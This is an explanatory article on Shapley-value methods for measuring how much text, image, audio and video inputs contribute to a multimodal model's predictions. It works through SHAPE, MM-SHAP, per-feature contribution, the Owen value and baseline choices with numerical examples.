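# Shapley values as a measure of what each input modality contributes to a prediction, and how far they explain the model

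## What is a modality contribution, and what does a Shapley value measure?

A multimodal model makes predictions from more than one kind of input, such as text, images, sound recordings or blood results. Each kind of input is called a modality. In visual question answering, for example, the model receives a picture and a question about it. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) gives the example question "What kind of store is this?" with the answer "bakery". A medical example is the model in *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026), which combines an image with the patient's clinical data to detect oral potentially malignant disorders, conditions of the mouth that can turn into cancer.

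A modality contribution is a number that represents how much one type of input had to do with a model's output. One way to calculate it is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

Multimodal models differ in where they combine their inputs. In early fusion, the model joins the inputs into one representation at the start and processes them together. In late fusion, it processes each modality separately and then combines the outputs. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) classes the image-and-text model LXMERT as early fusion and CLIP, which encodes images and text separately, as late fusion. Late fusion lets developers reuse models already trained on single modalities, but *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) notes that it ignores the low-level connections between the inputs.

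### Unimodal collapse

A multimodal model may rely on one modality and largely ignore the others, a failure researchers call unimodal collapse. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of a model that answers "two" to every "How many...?" question because "two" was the most frequent answer in its training data.

Answering from the question alone, without using the picture, can score surprisingly well. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the "How many" questions in VQA, a widely used dataset of pictures and questions. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the pictures and mostly asked about things that were there.

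Agrawal and colleagues checked whether models of the time had learned such habits. They took 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images and counted how often a model's answer stayed the same. For 56% of the questions, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The winner of that year's VQA challenge did so for 40%. Some of this repetition was correct. For example, "What covers the ground?" occurred in the dataset only with pictures of snow. On questions where the answer stayed the same for 50% to 55% of the images, each of the three models scored above its own overall average (73% against 60% for the challenge winner), so the habit did not show up as low accuracy on those questions.

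Goyal and colleagues responded by pairing images. For each question, they looked for a second, similar image with a different answer, so that a model that ignored the image would get at least one of the two wrong. Three models trained on the original data scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the paired version.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. How much accuracy models keep depends a great deal on the questions, though. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports the same test for six open-weight models on a benchmark with questions written directly from the image. Without the image, their accuracy fell to roughly 1–9%.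 On the benchmark's easiest questions they scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it.

A developer who sees only the benchmark score cannot tell these situations apart, which is the main reason people want a separate number for each modality.

### Four runs of one model

The terms "player", "coalition" and "payoff" come from game theory. The players are the units that will receive a value. Here they are the two whole modalities, although a researcher can also make every word and image patch a player. A coalition is a subset of the players that the researcher shows to the model while removing the rest. Removing a player means putting something in its place, such as black pixels for an image. The payoff is the number assigned to each coalition, which here is the model's confidence in one particular answer.

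Two players make four coalitions, so the researcher runs the model four times. Suppose the confidence is 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with the image alone, 0.50 with the text alone and 0.90 with both. The image's share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 depends on the order in which the inputs are added. The image adds 0.20 if it comes before the text and 0.40 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.30.

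| Order of joining | Image adds | Text adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image, then text | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Text, then image | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

So the image receives 0.30 and the text 0.50. These sum to 0.80, which is the 0.90 the model assigns to the answer with both inputs minus the 0.10 it assigns with neither. That 0.10 is not attributed to either modality.

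A simpler method is ablation, which removes one input from the full set and records the drop. The drop is 0.40 for the image and 0.60 for the text. These add up to 1.00, more than the total rise of 0.80, because ablation counts the benefit of having both inputs together twice. Measuring each input on its own gives 0.20 for the image and 0.40 for the text, which leaves 0.20 of the rise unassigned.

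Ablation does worse still when one input can replace another. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove together are worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. If one player owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove, removing either owner of a right glove still leaves a pair. Ablation therefore gives both of them zero, even though no pair is possible without a right glove. The Shapley values are 0.667 for the owner of the left glove and 0.167 for each of the others. Like the two right gloves, a scan and a written report that repeats what is on the scan can substitute for each other.

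### The general formula

For any number of players, write N for the full set, n for its size and v(S) for the payoff of a coalition S. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds what player i adds by joining the coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition that player i could join, including the empty one. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which the members of S come before player i and everyone else comes after. There are n! orders in which n players can join. The players before i can be ordered in |S|! ways and those after in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so the share is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!.

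The players text, image and audio can join in six orders. Audio joins first in two of them, so the empty coalition has weight 1/3 in audio's Shapley value. It joins last in two, so the coalition of text and image also has weight 1/3. It joins text alone in one order and image alone in another, so each of those coalitions has weight 1/6. Shapley presents the value as the amount a player can expect to add when all the players join in random order.

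### Four axioms

One could average in other ways, for example by giving every coalition the same weight. The argument for Shapley's weights is that they follow from four conditions on a fair division:

- Efficiency: the values of all the players add up to v(N) − v(∅), the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. Nothing is left over and nothing counts twice.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value. Names and positions make no difference.
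- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two separate games. This is why a researcher can calculate values for single examples and average them over a dataset.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley published this result in 1953 with a slightly different list. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives his original three axioms, one of which combines efficiency and the null player condition. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to impose the axioms on the games that can be built, by adding and subtracting, from the given game and its subgames (the same game with some of the players left out). This largely answers the objection that the proof needs the rule to satisfy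 the axioms across all conceivable games, whereas somebody explaining a prediction has just one.

The wording of the axioms, such as efficiency, matters when the players are inputs to a model. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a paper on speech recognition from sound and video, describes efficiency as contributions that sum to the total payoff. This is exact only when the empty coalition has a payoff of zero, which it does not in the example above. Hu and colleagues explicitly subtract the empty coalition's payoff from the total.

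The null-player axiom guarantees zero credit only for an input that never changes the payoff. An input with no observed information, such as a scan the patient never had, can still receive credit, because whatever fills the gap can change the output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls this "phantom attribution".

### From economics to SHAP

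Shapley was dividing the proceeds of cooperation among people. Besides the glove market, his 1967 paper covers how to split a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the land. Statisticians and computer scientists later replaced the people with a model's inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe three such methods that preceded their own. Shapley regression values required training a new model for every subset of the inputs. Shapley sampling values avoided retraining by keeping one model and replacing missing inputs with samples from the training data. Quantitative Input Influence, developed independently, used almost the same sampling procedure.

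Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that these three belonged to one family with three other explanation methods, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had not started from game theory. All six approximate the model's output near one input by a constant plus one number for each feature that is present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and M is the number of features. Lundberg and Lee required three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output; an absent feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, that feature's number must not go down. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. They named the method SHAP, for Shapley Additive Explanations. It defines a coalition's payoff as the model's expected output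 when only the features in that coalition are known.

SHAP is now routine in clinical work with several modalities. For example, *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) adapts it to a model that takes time series and clinical notes as input, and treats each time step and each position in the notes as a separate feature.

The uniqueness theorem is probably the most common reason people give for trusting Shapley values, but it takes the payoff function as fixed and leaves open which one to use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which studies image-and-text classifiers, runs the same four coalitions as the example above but records the log-odds of the predicted class, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Converting the example's four confidences to log-odds gives Shapley values of about 1.77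 for the image and 2.62 for the text. The image's share of the total rises from 37.5% to about 40%, although the model and its inputs are the same and both sets of values satisfy every axiom.

### Change in output, gain in accuracy, manner of use

"The image contributed 0.30" could mean at least three things: the output changed when the model received the image, the image made the model more accurate, or the model drew the appropriate conclusion from the image. The calculation above supports only the first.

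That calculation did not use the correct answer. The payoff was the model's confidence in an answer, so the values would be the same if that answer were wrong. Parcalabescu and Frank chose Shapley values partly for this property. Suppose a model uses a picture but misinterprets it and answers incorrectly. Removing the picture cannot lower accuracy, because the answer was already wrong, so an accuracy test would measure no contribution from the picture. They also give a case in which the model is right. It has to decide whether a caption about a cat fits a picture of a dog, and it correctly predicts a mismatch. Without the picture, it still predicts a mismatch and is still correct. The accuracy test again measures no contribution from the picture, although the model may have compared the two inputs carefully.

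To find out whether a modality improves accuracy, a researcher can keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff. Hu and colleagues use accuracy over a dataset, and according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), some measure of predictive performance is the usual choice when the players are whole modalities. The result then depends on both the model and the dataset. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), dropping three-quarters of the image tokens (the pieces in which a model receives a picture) lowered two models' accuracy by only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. This does not show that the models' outputs hardly changed, because confidence can fall a long way before a "yes" becomes a "no". The remaining quarter of the tokens may also be enough to recognise an object.

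It also matters whether the result without a modality comes from the same model or from a separate one trained without that modality. Goyal and colleagues reported 48% accuracy from questions alone, against 54–60% for models with both inputs, but the 48% came from a separate network that had never received an image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier multimodal models they compared it with, as well as the average radiologist. Such experiments are good evidence that a benchmark has textual shortcuts, but they don't show whether any particular multimodal model uses them.

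How a model used a modality is harder to establish than either of these. An image value of 0.30 could come from a model that relied on a lesion, or from one that relied on the style of a particular clinic's camera because that clinic sees many serious cases. The four confidences might be identical for both models. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because the models in Asadi and colleagues' tests readily described pictures that nobody had supplied, and those descriptions looked no different from the ones they gave of real pictures. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore examines the model's internal representations. It compares the answers with and without the image to label which ones look ungrounded, then tests whether that label can be recovered from the internal states. The label is still a proxy, since one can't tell from the output alone whether an answer given with the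 image was actually based on it.

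## How are contribution scores for text, images and audio calculated?

To calculate a contribution score, a researcher must choose the players and the payoff. In a whole-modality game, each modality is one player, as in the four runs described above. In a token-level game, each word, image patch or video frame is a player, and the researcher then adds up their values by modality. Both kinds of game work with any payoff, such as accuracy, the probability of an answer, or its logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability). SHAPE uses whole modalities and accuracy, while MM-SHAP uses tokens and the model's output. If their scores for a model differ, either choice could be the reason.

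### SHAPE: one player per modality

With accuracy as the payoff, Hu and colleagues calculate each modality's Shapley value and divide it by the accuracy with all inputs present, so that they can compare models of different accuracy. With two modalities, the contribution score of modality 1 is

$$S_1 = \frac{1}{2V(1,2)}\bigl[V(1,2) - V(2) + V(1) - V(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

where V(1,2) is the accuracy with both modalities, V(1) and V(2) are the accuracies with one, and V(∅) is the accuracy with neither.

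When one modality is missing, Hu and colleagues replace it with zeros. When both are missing, they don't run the model, and instead set V(∅) to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the dataset. An all-zero input would produce the same answer every time, and that answer would depend on accidents of training such as the initial weights. One of the four payoffs therefore depends only on the dataset.

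If the four confidences in the earlier example (0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90) were accuracies, the image's Shapley value of 0.30 would give it a score of 0.30/0.90, or 33%, and the text would score 56%. The remaining 11% is the accuracy of guessing (0.10) divided by the full accuracy (0.90).

SHAPE also has a cooperation score for what the modalities achieve together beyond their separate gains:

$$C_{12} = V(1,2) - V(1) - V(2) + V(\varnothing)$$

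In the example, the interaction between the two inputs is 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.20. The interaction is negative when the inputs overlap, for example when a report repeats what a scan shows. To measure the interaction within a group of modalities that belongs to a larger set, Hu and colleagues treat the group as a single player and calculate its Shapley value. They then subtract the Shapley value that each member would have if the other members were absent.

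Hu and colleagues tested the scores on three datasets that they expected to differ. B-T4SA contains tweets with images, labelled for sentiment. The text alone is nearly sufficient to judge the sentiment, and many of the images are irrelevant. CMU-MOSEI contains recorded speech with transcripts, also labelled for sentiment. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Both inputs in SNLI are text, but they treated them as two modalities because the task can't be done properly without both. They trained early-fusion and late-fusion models on each dataset, along with two "dense" versions that mix the modalities at every layer.

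| Dataset | Fusion | Accuracy | Contribution scores | Cooperation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-T4SA | Early | 95.01 | image 0.52, text 64.40 | 1.04 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Early | 80.22 | audio −0.01, text 11.46 | −0.02 |
| SNLI | Early | 82.47 | premise 21.34, hypothesis 38.25 | 42.52 |
| SNLI | Late | 69.77 | premise 6.41, hypothesis 45.82 | 10.55 |
| SNLI | Dense, with learned mixing weights | 85.02 | premise 25.61, hypothesis 35.19 | 52.06 |

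The scores fit what Hu and colleagues knew about the data. Images contribute almost nothing on B-T4SA, where a text-only model reaches 94.89%. On SNLI, the late-fusion model has a low cooperation score and is much less accurate than the others, as one would expect if it combines the sentences too late to compare them.

SHAPE scores from datasets with different guessing rates are not directly comparable. Text scores 11.46 on CMU-MOSEI and 64.40 on B-T4SA, but on both datasets it accounts for nearly all of the accuracy above guessing. Always answering "positive" on CMU-MOSEI is right 71.04% of the time, so only (80.22 − 71.04)/80.22, or about 11%, of the model's accuracy is left to divide between the modalities. On B-T4SA, guessing one of the three labels is right about 33% of the time, which leaves 65% to divide.

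If a modality on its own does no better than guessing, then V(1) = V(∅), and the formulas make the cooperation score (divided by the full accuracy, as in the table) exactly twice that modality's contribution score. The results for images, audio and the early-fusion premise come very close to this, so in those cases the cooperation score adds little information beyond the weaker modality's contribution score.

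Hu and colleagues also compared SHAPE with the perceptual score, an earlier measure that swaps a modality's input for one from another example and records the fall in accuracy. Their formula and results suggest that the two measures give different contributions when there are only two modalities, although they write that the contributions are the same. For example, the premise in the early-fusion model has a perceptual score of 42.89, about twice its SHAPE contribution score of 21.34. The perceptual score is a form of ablation, so it counts the benefit of having both sentences twice, once for each sentence.

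### MM-SHAP: one player per token

A game whose players are whole modalities can't show which word or which part of the picture mattered. Parcalabescu and Frank score the individual pieces first, then the modality. The procedure for one picture and one text is as follows.

1. Divide the text into tokens and the picture into patches. Every token and every patch is a player.
2. Form coalitions from all the players together, without regard to modality. Replace each missing text token with the model's mask token and set the pixels of each missing patch to zero. Run the model and record its output, for example the probability that a caption matches the picture.
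3. Estimate the Shapley value of each player from a random sample of coalitions, since there are far too many to run them all.
4. Take the absolute value of each estimate, and add up the absolute values within each modality.
5. Divide each modality's sum by the total for both.

In symbols, if φⱼ is the Shapley value of player j,

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

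V-SHAP, the share for vision, is Φ_I divided by the same total, so the two shares sum to 100%. Parcalabescu and Frank's printed formula for φⱼ lacks a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of players. This makes every value n times too large but doesn't affect the shares, because the factor cancels.

The models use special tokens to separate inputs and to collect information for the final decision. Parcalabescu and Frank give these tokens a value of zero because the tokens combine information from both modalities and so belong to neither. They also remove patches from the picture itself rather than from the features the model extracts from it. LXMERT receives a picture as a set of regions that a separate network has already processed. The features of one region may contain information about its neighbours, so deleting a region at that stage could leave some of its content behind.

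### The case against accuracy as the payoff

Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is aimed at measures that define the importance of vision as

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{vision}, \text{text}) - \text{Acc}(\varnothing, \text{text})$$

In the earlier example of a cat caption with a picture of a dog, V = 1 − 1 = 0. Mismatched pairs in general give the same result, because a caption doesn't match a missing picture any better than it matches the wrong one. On this task, an accuracy test of this kind can therefore detect the use of vision only on matching pairs. This limitation matters because judging whether a picture and a caption match is one of the main tasks on which developers train these models.

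Accuracy tests are also of little use when a model performs badly. Parcalabescu and Frank included a version of ALBEF, another image-and-text model, fine-tuned to answer questions. It could no longer match images with captions and called every pair a mismatch. Removing an input could not lower its accuracy on the matching pairs, which was already zero, but could still change the probabilities behind its answers.

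Their last objection is that ablation results may describe the task more than the model. LXMERT answered 31% of visual questions correctly without the picture and 8% without the question. Any competent model would show a similar gap, because a question that begins "How many" reveals that the answer is a number, whereas a picture alone doesn't indicate what is being asked. The gap therefore doesn't show that LXMERT relies mostly on text.

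These are good reasons to replace accuracy with a graded output such as a probability, but they do not justify using tokens as players, since a researcher could use the same probability in a game where each player is a whole modality. They also do not show that a percentage share is the right summary. When a caption clearly doesn't fit, the match probability may be close to zero with or without the picture, and the token values may all be tiny. Token magnitudes that sum to 0.002 for text and 0.001 for the image give text a 67% share, just as sums of 0.40 and 0.20 would. The share does not show how much the inputs changed the output, so it needs to appear alongside the total magnitude.

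### Text generated one token at a time

The models in the original MM-SHAP experiments produced a single number or chose an answer. A model that writes its answer produces a series of tokens, each with its own probability, and part of the input may matter for one token but not the next. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) therefore calculate a separate set of Shapley values for every output token. This gives a matrix with one row for each text token or image patch in the input and one column for each output token.

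To reduce the matrix to one share, they first divide each entry by the sum of the absolute values in its column:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

Here φⱼᵗ is the value of input token j for output token t. The division puts the columns on the same scale, because otherwise an output token with large values would count for more than one with small values. Next they average each row over the T output tokens, keeping the signs:

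$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$$

Only then do they take absolute values, add them up by modality and divide by the total, as in the original method.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* uses the same kind of matrix for speech recognition from sound and video, but reduces it differently. It takes absolute values at the start and adds up all the entries for each modality:

$$\text{A-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{audio}} \sum_{t} |\phi_{j,t}|}{\sum_{j} \sum_{t} |\phi_{j,t}|}$$

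The order of averaging and taking absolute values can greatly change a modality's share. Suppose a model receives one text token and one image patch and outputs two tokens. For the first output token, the text has a value of +0.6 and the image +0.4. For the second, the text has −0.6 and the image +0.4. Averaging the signed values gives 0 for the text and 0.4 for the image, so the text's share is 0%. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.6 for the text and 0.4 for the image, so the text's share is 60%.

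Dividing each column by its total also affects the scores. Suppose the text and image have values of 0.90 and 0.10 for one output token, and 0.02 and 0.08 for another. If each column is scaled to the same total, the text receives 55%. If the magnitudes are added directly, as in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, it receives 84%, because the first token's values are much larger. Parcalabescu and Frank weight the output tokens equally because they expect them all to be equally important, but they acknowledge that they cannot show that averaging is better than the alternatives.

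Equal weights are questionable when some words are predictable from the ones before. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, the payoff is the log-probability of each output token given the inputs in the coalition and the tokens already written. If a speaker says "thank you very much", the model may easily guess "much" from the first three words, even with most of the sound removed. The column for "much" would then contain small values, and scaling them up would give them the same influence as the values for a word that the model could only have got from the recording. Without scaling, "much" counts for little. But the earlier words may themselves have come from the sound, and neither method traces this indirect effect back to the input.

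*Dr. SHAP-AV* uses the same matrix to calculate A-SHAP for consecutive windows of the output, which shows whether the balance between sound and video changes as the sentence proceeds. It also divides the input into stretches of time and calculates what fraction of each stretch's total magnitude belongs to each part of the output. If early sounds and lip movements mattered mostly for early words, the largest fractions would lie along the diagonal of the resulting grid.

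These studies differ in what they count as text. *Dr. SHAP-AV* excludes the written instructions to the model from the scoring and divides 100% of the contribution between sound and video. In Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 experiments, the text is the whole prompt, which in multiple-choice tasks includes the instructions and answer options as well as the caption. A high text share in those tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the caption's wording.

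### Absolute values, averages and the axioms

The Shapley values of the tokens satisfy all four axioms (apart from sampling error), but the modality share is a different quantity calculated from them. For example, three text tokens might have values of +0.30, −0.28 and +0.02, and two image patches might have values of +0.20 and +0.10.

| | Text | Image | Total | Text share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
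| Signed sum | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 67% |

The signed values add up to 0.34, the change in the model's output, as the efficiency axiom requires. The absolute values add up to 0.90, which doesn't correspond to any such change. A T-SHAP of 67% therefore means that text tokens make up 67% of the total absolute value, not that text accounts for 67% of the prediction.

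Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because they wanted to know whether a token was active, not which way it pushed the output. In one of their examples, a caption wrongly mentions a keyboard where the picture shows a phone. For one version of ALBEF, the word "keyboard" correctly lowered the match score, while other words raised it. With signed sums, these effects would partly cancel, and the text would seem to matter less because the model had noticed the wrong word.

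Signed shares can also exceed 100%. If the text has a value of +0.10 and the image −0.08, the total is 0.02 and the text's share is 500%. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the signed sums undivided, in the units of the payoff. In the table above, the text raised the output by 0.04 and the image raised it by 0.30. Reporting the magnitudes separately would show that the small figure for text came from two large effects in opposite directions.

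Additivity does not carry over to the shares either. Parcalabescu and Frank cite it as the reason they can average MM-SHAP scores over a dataset. It justifies averaging the signed Shapley values of corresponding players, but a share is a ratio of absolute values. Suppose the magnitudes are 0.08 for text and 0.02 for the image in one example, and 0.10 and 0.90 in another. The text shares are 80% and 10%, which average 45%. Adding up the magnitudes before dividing gives a text share of 0.18/1.10, or 16%. The 45% average is still a legitimate description of the dataset, in which every example counts equally however little its inputs changed the output, but it needs a justification other than additivity.

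The null-player axiom applies better to modalities. A token that never changes the output adds nothing to its modality's sum, so a modality containing only such tokens has a share of zero, as long as some token in another modality has an effect. Symmetry holds between individual tokens, but it can fail between modalities because one modality may have more tokens than another.

### How the number of players changes the result

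Suppose a model answers correctly only when it has all three of its input tokens, one from the image and two from the text. Let the payoff be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the token-level game, whichever token joins last raises the payoff from 0 to 1. Each token is last in a third of the orders, so each receives 1/3 and the text receives 2/3 in total. In the whole-modality game, the image and the text are both necessary, so each receives 1/2. All the values are positive, so taking absolute values does not cause the difference.

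With more tokens, the same reasoning gives the text a share of m/(m + k) if the model needs all m text tokens and all k image patches. With 20 text tokens and 16 patches, the text's share is 56%. Dividing the same picture into 36 patches lowers that share to 36%, although neither the model nor its input has changed.

More tokens can also reduce a modality's share. Suppose the model needs the image token and either one of the two text tokens, perhaps because they are synonyms. This is the glove market from the previous section, with the image as the left glove and the text tokens as the two right ones. The image receives 2/3 and each text token 1/6, so the text receives 1/3 in total. In the whole-modality game it would again receive 1/2. In such cases, extra tokens increase a modality's share if they are all necessary and reduce it if they can replace each other. Consecutive video frames are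 often nearly identical, so this reduction may well be important for video.

The two games give each modality the same score when the payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends only on the image. The signed values of the text tokens then add up to the text's part, however many tokens there are. The choice of players matters when the effect of the text depends on the image, which is the situation people build multimodal models to handle.

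Taking absolute values also makes the contribution scores depend on the number of players, even when the modalities are independent. For example, if a patch with a value of +0.10 is split into two smaller patches with values of +0.15 and −0.05, the total magnitude rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

### Matching the number of players

To fix this, Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer. Most images had 16 patches in the original experiments and 36 in the 2024 experiments, where prompts made the text longer.

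*Dr. SHAP-AV* matches the modalities by time. One of its models, Whisper-Flamingo, receives 50 sound features per second but only 25 video frames, so the method masks the sound features in pairs to make every player cover 0.04 seconds.

Matching the number of patches to the number of text tokens makes 50% a more natural reference point, since each modality would then get a 50% share if the model needed every token and every patch. Matching doesn't help when one modality contains more repetition than the other. If there are two patches and two text tokens, and a model needs both patches but only one of the tokens, the text receives only 17%. Adjusting the patches to the text also turns the same picture into a different set of players when somebody rewrites the caption.

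### Per-feature contribution

A researcher can also divide by the numbers instead of matching them. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) study multiple-choice questions about videos and treat the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities. Their players are whole frames, whole words, numbers and punctuation marks, so the values don't depend on how a model splits words into tokens. The payoff is the logit of the correct answer.

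Their "modality contribution" is calculated like the MM-SHAP share. They point out that a modality with very many features can reach a large total from many small values, and so they add a second score, the per-feature contribution. For a modality m with nₘ features, they take the average magnitude and divide it by the sum of the averages for all the modalities:

$$M_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in m} |\phi_i|, \qquad \text{PFC}_m = \frac{M_m}{\sum_k M_k}$$

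The two scores can rank models in opposite ways. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, video had a modality contribution of 20% for InternVideo, which received 10 frames, and 30% for the newer VideoLLaMA3, which received up to 180. Video's per-feature contribution was 51% for InternVideo and 14% for VideoLLaMA3. VideoLLaMA3's frames had more influence in total, but each frame had much less influence relative to a word.

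Pollard and Wray present their method as independent of a modality's length. This holds when the model needs the image token and both text tokens, since per-feature contribution then gives each modality 50%. But adding a feature that does nothing lowers a modality's average. If the text also contains a third token that the model ignores, the text's per-feature contribution drops from 50% to 40%, while its share in the token-level game stays at 67%. Padding a video with irrelevant frames would lower the video's score in the same way. Per-feature contribution is best understood as a comparison between a typical frame and a typical word, and it does not measure how much the model depends on the video as a whole.

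### Grouped players and the Owen value

The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, keeps individual tokens as players without letting their number determine the modality's total. It is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, and it averages only over the orders in which each group's members join consecutively.

If a model needs the image token I and the text tokens A and B, there are six possible orders of the three tokens. The Owen value leaves out A–I–B and B–I–A because the image comes between the two text tokens. In the remaining four orders, the image is last twice and each text token is last once, so the image receives 1/2 and the text tokens receive 1/4 each.

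The Owen values within a modality always add up to that modality's Shapley value in the whole-modality game. The table compares the text's share across methods.

| What the model needs | Token-level share | Per-feature contribution | Whole-modality game or Owen value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The image token and both text tokens | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| The image token and either text token | 33% | 20% | 50% |
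| The image token and two text tokens, with a third text token ignored | 67% | 40% | 50% |
| Both of two patches and either text token | 17% | 17% | 50% |

This agreement depends on keeping the signs of the Owen values. If a researcher adds up their absolute values instead, positive and negative effects no longer cancel, and the sum may again differ from the modality's value.

The Owen value also requires a decision about which players belong together. If the model needs both a video and a text, each receives 1/2. If the researcher treats the question and the answer options as separate modalities, as Pollard and Wray do, and the model needs all three, the video receives 1/3. The result therefore depends on how many modalities the researcher defines, though no longer on how many tokens each one has.

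## What does it mean to remove a modality?

Most models can't run with an input missing. A network that answers questions about pictures, for example, needs both pixel values and words as input. To remove a modality, researchers therefore replace it with a substitute, called the baseline. Two baselines can give the same model very different scores on the same example.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. It describes each method by three independent choices: how the method removes an input, which output or error it measures, and how it condenses the results into a score. Using the Shapley value settles the third choice but leaves the first two open.

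Researchers can sometimes avoid baselines. They can train a separate model for every subset of the inputs, but the Shapley values then describe a family of models instead of the one in use. If the model is a transformer (a network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens), they can instead leave out a modality's tokens, because a transformer can run on a shorter sequence. The output is still hard to interpret if the model was not trained on such short sequences.

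### Zeros, mask tokens and averages

The simplest baseline is a fixed input, such as the black patches and mask tokens in MM-SHAP or the zeros in SHAPE. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this approach Baseline Shapley. If x is the example and x′ the baseline, the payoff of a coalition S is

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

where f is the model. With a black picture as the baseline, the image's Shapley value answers the question "How does the output change when this picture replaces a black one?"

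A model may still react to an image that has been replaced with black pixels. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many black pixels "dog". An explanation of its prediction for a photograph of a dog may depend heavily on that tendency. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, criticise MM-SHAP as sensitive to such masking artefacts.

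A black baseline can also hide something the model relies on. Replacing an already black patch with black changes nothing, so the patch's Shapley value is zero. This matters for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a dark area may be the reason for the diagnosis.

Mask tokens are a better choice for a language model trained to fill in masked words, because its training inputs included the token. But many coalitions mask most of a sentence, which may be far more than was masked in training. Deleting the words instead shortens the text and moves the remaining words to new positions.

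With numerical data, researchers often replace each feature of the removed modality with its average. The average can be an impossible value. If 30% of patients carry a gene, the average is 0.3, but each patient's value is either 0 or 1. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when the model is linear and the features are independent, averages give the same Shapley values as drawing replacements from the data. This is a good justification for using them, but models that combine modalities are rarely linear.

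The freedom to choose a baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a person who was denied a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit, and the explanation covers only features the applicant can change, such as education. A researcher can also use a counterfactual baseline, which differs from the original input only in the detail of interest.

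### Inputs from other examples

Instead of a fixed baseline, a researcher can take the missing input from other examples in the dataset and average the model's outputs. This is marginal replacement:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

Here X is an example drawn at random, independently of the remaining inputs. The image's value now measures how this picture changes the output compared with a random picture from the dataset.

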